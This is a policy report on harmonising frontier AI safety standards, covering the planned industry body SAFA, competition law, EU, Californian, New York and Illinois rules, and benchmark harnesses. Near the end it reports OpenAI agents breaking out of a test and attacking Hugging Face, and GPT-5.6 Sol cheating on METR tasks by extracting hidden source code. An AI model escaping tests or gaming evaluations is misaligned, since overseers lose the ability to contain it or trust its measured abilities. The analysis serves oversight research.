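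The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would come much closer to writing a common core. The idea became prominent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

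Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The main public source on the plan is The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published nine days later. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, could not confirm it independently.

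The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Later reports conflict on whether they have, so it seems safest to treat SAFA as a plan until the companies publish its rules and membership.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* says SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice. This last task may matter most for harmonisation, because developers have made similar-sounding promises and interpreted them differently.

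The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members think it has too few resources. If SAFA both wrote and ran the tests, developers would at least get consistent results. But an organisation that the developers created would then be judging their models, and it might be slow to admit that its own test had missed something.

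Membership is also undecided. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify.

The people the group had considered for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were possible chairs. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. SAFA had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would need to recuse themselves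 from some decisions, because METR might want to qualify as an auditor under SAFA's rules and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement, because nobody has said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by its members and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. FINRA can fine or expel members. An expelled firm generally has to stop serving the public, whereas an AI developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

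Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Gold (2026) says in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to find consensus in the industry first.

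Both companies whose leaders opposed the body signed the Accord days after SAFA's plans became public. They may find it easier to accept controls they each design themselves than a standard their competitors help to write. If so, the consensus the White House asked for will be hard to reach on the requirements that most need to be common.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want to agree on

OpenAI and Amodei each published proposals on 30 November. They both want shared rules but put the main limit in different places.

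In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants shared standards that let companies take different technical approaches, and it proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has N tokens, and the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next at point i. Then:

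Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i ln p_i)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but their results are comparable only if they use the same procedure, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. They predicted the passage equally well, but if the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4. Developers could make their results comparable by measuring prediction per character on the same text, which no model should have seen in training.

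Even then, outsiders would learn about a model's general ability from its perplexity, but little about any specific danger. Two models that predict ordinary text equally well could differ greatly in how well they break into computers. The measure might help show when the whole field is accelerating, but a common core would still need separate tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

Amodei is more concerned with speed. In September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and on 30 November he added a second part with a new commitment, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The aim is to stop the new model from immediately helping to build its successor, and to give people time to study the new model.

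Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is short, and compares it with a period of more than 60 days. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, a 14-day delay covers about a tenth of the time between leading models, while 60 days would cover nearly half. Staff can also keep using the previous model during the delay. The commitment is probably only a small burden on Anthropic, which makes it easier for competitors to copy but also limits how much it can slow them down.

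According to elbalad.news' *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Amodei wrote that only law, not voluntary promises, can ensure that every company complies, and that American and European laws should set a minimum, not a ceiling. Until such laws exist, any wider delay would depend on an agreement between competitors, which competition law may forbid.

### May competitors agree on safety?

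Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the reason for them, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making products easier to compare. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

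Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust claim than it might seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an association whose ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The association argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because companies cannot claim under the rule of reason that "competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an association that disagreed had to ask Congress to change the law.

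The engineers had suppressed competition on price, but a standard that describes what a safe product must do still lets companies compete to meet it. Courts generally accept such standards but look closely at how an industry writes them.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can use a common standard to keep out a competitor's product. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many American states adopted as law. The code allowed steel tubing around electrical wires. A maker of plastic tubing proposed allowing its product too, and a panel of the association supported the proposal. Before the final vote at the annual meeting, steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

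The plastic tubing company sued and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The steel company argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which is normally protected. The Supreme Court disagreed because the vote took place in a private association among people with money at stake. It said private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops people with a financial interest from biasing the result.

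A vote at SAFA on which safeguards count as adequate would carry the same risk. If three developers wrote a rule that happened to fit their own products and excluded a competitor's equally safe method, the competitor could cite this case. So requiring an outcome and leaving the method open would help legally as well as technically.

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that has notified the competition authorities pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. SAFA could qualify if it let others take part, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic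 would still face the ordinary rules.

European law leads to similar advice. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A SAFA that punished members for ignoring its standards would not meet the condition that compliance be voluntary. It would not be illegal for that reason alone, but the companies would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm to competition and that consumers received a fair share of those benefits.

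The same guidelines have a separate chapter on sustainability standards, which can bind the companies that take part as long as each remains free to do more. That condition fits a minimum safety standard well. It is unclear whether AI safety would count as sustainability, though the guidelines define the term broadly enough to include human rights.

A European case from 2021 shows why the freedom to do more matters. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that reduces harmful emissions from diesel cars. They had also reassured one another that none would clean exhaust gases beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such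 as standardising the neck of the tank and discussing quality standards for the fluid.

AI developers could make much the same distinction. They could all use a common test and still compete, as with the tank neck. But a private understanding that nobody needs to exceed the common safeguards would resemble the conduct that led to the fine.

### Agreeing on tests and agreeing to slow down

The table gives a rough guide to how American courts might treat different agreements between developers. No court has ruled on any of these types of agreement in frontier AI.

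| What developers agree | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Names for levels of danger, and a common test | Rule of reason, with low risk if the process is open |
| To warn one another about attacks and weaknesses | Rule of reason, with low risk if they leave out prices and product plans |
| To require certain safeguards before release | Rule of reason, with more risk if the safeguards exclude a competitor's safe product |
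| To refuse together to deal with companies outside the agreement | High risk as a boycott |
| To delay all releases or limit training for a fixed period | High risk as a cut in output |

The fourth row limits one way of putting pressure on outsiders. A large customer can decide on its own to buy only from developers that meet the common core, but developers would risk a lawsuit if they jointly told chip suppliers not to serve a competitor.

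The last row is the hardest. The usual argument for slowing down together is that competition makes companies build dangerous models too quickly, and the engineers lost with a similar argument. A court might see a pause in training as an ordinary cut in output, or it might treat the pause as a new kind of safety measure and consider its benefits.

Developers can reduce the risk by agreeing on a common test instead of a release date. If they agree that nobody releases a model before March, a careful company gains nothing by finishing its safety work early. Requiring every model to pass the test before release may cause just as long a delay, but companies can still compete to pass sooner, which gives them a reason to get better at safety. That rule is also easier to defend. It would not satisfy people who want a pause because they think no existing test is good enough. Outlook Business' *OpenAI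 scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

A company can legally slow down alone because Section 1 covers only agreements. Anthropic's 14-day delay is therefore lawful, and so is a competitor's independent decision to copy it. A public offer to wait 60 days if others did the same would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted it.

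Amodei has called for a narrow waiver of competition law to let companies coordinate. White House support cannot replace such a waiver. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The Accord is therefore unlikely to protect an agreement to delay models, even if officials encourage one at the regular meetings.

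Real government supervision can protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commission rates because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. SAFA would have no such supervisor under the current plan. By giving up federal oversight, the three companies lost a possible legal protection and a source of enforcement.

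Congress has also created narrow exceptions. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give participants a defence against competition claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials have to supervise participants' meetings and keep records of them.

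A waiver for AI could work the same way. It could cover common tests, warnings and temporary delays, exclude prices and customers, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. This would address the main worry about secret deals, but officials would still have to judge whether a delay served the public or mainly helped the companies already ahead.

### Would the leading companies write rules that only they can afford?

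李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to new competitors, particularly developers of open models. The founders would write the benchmarks that determine whose models need evaluation, and they already have the staff and computing power to meet expensive requirements.

Suppose the full set of tests and audits costs $5 million for each model. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of that revenue on testing and auditing one model, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The large company might therefore welcome a costly standard even if it did little for safety.

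Zuckerberg and Huang have interests of their own. Meta competes with the three founders' companies, and Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster. The objection may still be right, since competitors are often the first to notice an unfair rule.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It says that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year, and it wants government to set mandatory standards with the developers' advice. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

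Both objections can be true of the same standard. It could require so much paperwork that start-ups struggle to comply, yet set its thresholds so high that the founding developers never have to delay a model. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had more than a hundred management practices but did not make its members cut pollution faster.

One response would be to let any developer join SAFA, see drafts and vote. This would also help with competition law, but it wouldn't make the tests cheaper. The steel producers won their vote because anyone could join, so SAFA would need to limit how many votes one company and its allies could control.

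Seats for outsiders would deal with that more directly. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, and the industry's elected seats include three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. SAFA could give similar seats to security researchers, small developers and businesses that use the models. The outsiders would need their own technical staff, though, or they would depend on the large developers to explain what they were voting on.

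The best answer to the cost problem is to scale requirements to risk. Hassabis said in October that certification should be "proportionate with the risks" and able to change quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. In the invented example, every developer could first run a $50,000 screening test and pay for the full set of tests only if its model came close to a dangerous threshold. The start-up's cost would fall from 25% of its revenue to 0.25% if its model was harmless.

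A start-up whose model did come close would still face the full cost of testing. That seems right, because a small company's dangerous model can do as much damage as a large one's. SAFA could reduce the start-up's cost without relaxing the requirement by paying for the tests from a common fund, with contributions based on revenue. SAFA's founders would then pay most of the cost of the rules they wrote, which would give them a reason to leave out tests that did little for safety.

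## Can laws in several places supply the common core?

Unlike the developers' own organisations, a law can bind companies that don't want to join. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for the most capable AI models. Most leading developers want customers in all four places, so these laws could in principle supply a common core without the companies having to agree on one.

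The EU's AI Act sets general duties for such models. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the severe risks. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and lawmakers then rewrote it to follow California's text closely. Illinois based many of the core duties in its SB 315 on these two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

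All four laws identify the models they cover partly by how many arithmetic operations went into training them.

| | EU AI Act and its code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Companies it covers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California | Large frontier developers, as in California and New York |
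| What they must publish | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where this helps to reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full versions | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as California | The same, plus audit results |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company, in a form the code prescribes | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | An independent audit every year |
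| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |

Lawyers disagree about how much the American laws have in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "a de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Each description is partly right, because the laws cover similar subjects but differ on outside checks. Every company also still sets its own thresholds.

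### Enforcing a rule or a promise

A law can harmonise standards by requiring every company to do the same thing, such as report incidents within 72 hours. A law can also require each company to write its own safety framework and then punish it for breaking that framework, as California does. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists failure to comply with one's own framework among the violations that can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

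Enforcing developers' promises gives them a reason to make those promises vague. Suppose Developer A promises to run the simulated network attack 200 times before every release, while Developer B promises to "assess cyber risk using appropriate methods". Both are late with a launch, so A stops after 150 attempts and B after 10. If each model succeeds in 1% of attempts, A has a 78% chance of seeing at least one success and B has a 10% chance. Yet A has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while B has probably complied.

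California's law limits this a little, because it lists the subjects a framework must address and requires a company to publish its reasons for any important change. But a company can still address a subject vaguely. This incentive may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal requirements, though regulators may also ask for different details.

The EU code limits how vague companies can be but leaves them some choice. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define levels by measurable capabilities, including at least one level that its models have not reached. Two companies could still set that level at quite different points.

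The penalties also differ. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. Lawmakers cut California's maximum from $10 million while the bill was in the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. A $1 million fine will not persuade a large developer to delay a valuable model, but a public finding that the developer broke its own safety rules might worry its customers and insurers.

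### A shared definition of catastrophe

The American laws agree most closely on what counts as a catastrophe. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. New York's act originally set the threshold at 100 people, but the rewritten version follows California. The same figures appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed.

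A risk threshold needs to specify both how severe a harm is and how likely it is, and these figures specify only the severity. One developer could refuse to release a model with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of such an incident while another accepted a one in 100 chance, and both would be using the statutory definition.

The definitions also differ on which incidents count. Suppose a criminal directs a model to write malicious software that causes $2 billion in damage. California's law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it probably excludes this case. The FRONTIER Act also counts help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. A framework that complied with California's law could therefore leave out much of the danger that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds describe.

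EU law sets no minimum number of victims. The AI Act defines systemic risk by serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale, so it covers harms such as manipulation that might never produce one incident with 50 victims. A single death can be a serious incident that a company must report.

Reporting duties differ even where laws use the same term for an event. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of California's "critical safety incidents" to those that result in harm. Loss of control over a model counts in California only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, so California's rule on loss of control probably did not require a report, though its separate rule on models that deceive their developers might have. The federal bill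 makes any loss of control reportable within 72 hours. This broader definition is more useful for a common core because the public learns about failures before they cause death or injury.

### Who accepted the EU code

Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three of its chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

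Meta must still obey the Act. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, whereas Meta has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough and can expect more questions. This resembles a common core that sets the outcome and lets developers choose the method, while giving them one method already known to be acceptable.

xAI's partial signature is encouraging for a narrow core. A company that disliked most of the code still accepted the chapter on severe risks, which it could do only because the drafters had kept that chapter separate. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who write common safety rules should not bundle them with copyright or other disputes.

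Signing the code does not guarantee that outsiders can compare companies. Mistral AI signed it, but in December 2025 METR found no published safety framework from the company. The code requires signatories to send their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so the regulator may know much that the public and other developers do not.

### When the strictest rule spreads

A company that faces several sets of rules often finds it cheapest to follow the strictest everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the strictest rule is European. Incident reports are an American example. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while Illinois requires a report to two state authorities within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*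 (2026). A developer with one security team will probably prepare every report within 72 hours, because it would gain little by waiting to tell California about an incident it had already reported in Illinois.

Companies stop applying the strictest rule everywhere when it is cheaper to keep a separate version of the product for the place that requires it. Suppose a European rule requires a filter that would cost a company $40 million a year in lost customers outside Europe, and keeping a separate European version costs $15 million. The company will use the filter only in Europe. If the filter cost only $8 million outside Europe, the company would use it everywhere.

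How easily a company can vary its practices by country depends on what the rule regulates. A developer trains a model once and must protect the same weights from theft everywhere, so it tends to apply one country's rules on training, weight security and pre-release testing to all its markets. Filters and identity checks are easier to switch on by country. A company can also withhold a product from a market. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new image-and-text Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about privacy law, but a developer could respond to a safety rule in the same way.

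Safeguards that apply only in some countries work badly against severe risks. If a company filters dangerous requests only from European users, an attacker in another country can use the unfiltered version against a European hospital. A strict law in one place can improve how a company builds and secures its models, but it gives residents there much less protection against misuse by people elsewhere.

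### China's rules

China's binding rules show how far a government can go in specifying a measurement procedure. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical document describes how to carry out the assessment. In one part, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

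None of the Western laws sets a common test and pass mark in this way. But the Chinese test mostly concerns what a model's answers contain, including political content and discrimination, and a set of questions is much easier to standardise than a test of hacking ability. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they would not apply to a dangerous model still inside a laboratory.

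For severe risks, China relies mainly on guidance and on industry commitments signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons but does not specify when a developer should stop. Chinese rules are unlikely to reach American companies through the Brussels effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their leading models in mainland China. Chinese developers that sell in Europe, however, must follow the EU's AI Act.

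### What Washington has tried

The United States has no federal law for frontier models. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review their models before release. The reviews are voluntary. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, and the government has not published the review framework.

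There may be good reasons for the secrecy, since a precise threshold could reveal which abilities worry the intelligence agencies. But a secret threshold can do little to harmonise standards. Even if officials applied the same test to every participating company, outsiders could not check that they had, and companies elsewhere could not adopt the threshold.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from the same month, recommends "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common approach first and Congress then turns it into national law. OpenAI would keep the main duties in the three state laws and add a federal test. Once CAISI, the government's testing centre, has enough staff and computing power, it would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. It could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could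 go ahead without penalty.

This would give the country a single examiner, which the state laws do not. The outcome would also depend heavily on CAISI's budget, because an understaffed CAISI might not produce a finding in time. A developer that disagreed with a finding could publish the finding with an explanation and release the model anyway. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision, but its wish for CAISI to build expertise before taking on more power is reasonable.

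The FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would divide developers of models above 10^26 operations by the developers' size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
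| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus assessments at least every six months of whether the framework is good enough |

The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion but earned only $80 million. That start-up would escape most of California's duties, which apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. However, the federal bill lets officials raise its size and computing thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

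The assessments address vague promises. Developer B could pass an audit of whether it kept its promise to use "appropriate methods", but an assessor might find the promise itself inadequate. Licensed private firms, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would carry out the assessments. The bill also requires a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

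Assessors would ask whether a company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard has a serious weakness, because a model can pass without a safeguard that would be well worth adding. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and $60 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut that harm to $10 billion. The model passes without the safeguard, even though adding it would leave society $49 billion better off. A rule would catch this if it required companies to add safeguards until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Assessors could also reach different answers about the same model, since each proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. The Commerce Department could narrow these differences through its minimum requirements for assessments.

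The bill's emergency power is stronger than anything in the state laws. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. This would be similar to the US nuclear regulator's power to shut down a plant. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

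### Should a federal law replace state laws?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws such as those on fraud. Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

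Industry groups mainly argue from cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that differing state definitions create uncertainty and burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

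The estimate covers all kinds of AI laws, so we can learn little from it about frontier safety. Three states have similar frontier laws, and their main duties apply to companies that can afford lawyers. Spillovers are a better argument for a national rule, since most of a dangerous model's victims may live outside the state that regulates its developer. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that states lack.

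Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". He objected to an earlier federal draft that would have frozen many state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Illinois's law gives his argument some support. It added an audit requirement that California and New York lack, and the federal bill now includes a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois.

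But the experiment has hardly begun. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so nobody knows yet whether they will find problems that companies missed or only confirm that the paperwork is in order. A federal ban on state rules before then would end the experiment without a result. The states have also copied one another so closely that they are testing few alternatives.

States are not entirely free to experiment now either. Fiefia's own frontier bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase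 State AI*, 2026). Congress can override state laws, so the wording of its bill matters a great deal.

Trahan changed her position on 19 November, publishing an outline under which the federal law would be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This would be minimum harmonisation in the European sense. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

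Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been injured, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but covered every loss of control. The state rule would be faster but narrower. Aviation authorities have a separate category for national rules that differ in character from the international ones, and American courts might need one too. The simplest answer would be to compare the laws provision by provision, so that a developer reported injuries within 24 hours and any other loss of control within 72. Companies would have more rules to follow, but both laws' protections would remain.

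Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can veto their bills. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. Unless they settle the question within weeks, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 with no federal frontier AI law in place.

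## How can outsiders check that different practices meet the same standard?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor working to a common core would also have to check whether developers measured their models in the same way and whether each company's safeguards achieve the required outcome. Outsiders can check a measurement by repeating it and a safeguard by trying to break it. They need to see a company's records and talk to its staff to find out whether it did what it promised.

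### How much the test set-up matters

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model had two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists them as 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

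| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Two testers could therefore find that this setting hardly matters, leave it out of their shared procedure, and then get very different results in another harness. Setting a fixed budget wouldn't have brought the scores together, because every run with the Provider Adapter cost less than every Standard run.

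Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the older model's score.

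A hacking test could have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't itself measure a danger. If the threshold were 80%, a model with Astra's scores would be well below it in one harness and well above it in the other. An attacker would use whichever set-up worked best, so the higher score should decide whether a developer must add safeguards. Outsiders would still need the common harness to compare companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and a common core could require the same.

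How testers treat cheating can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

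| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

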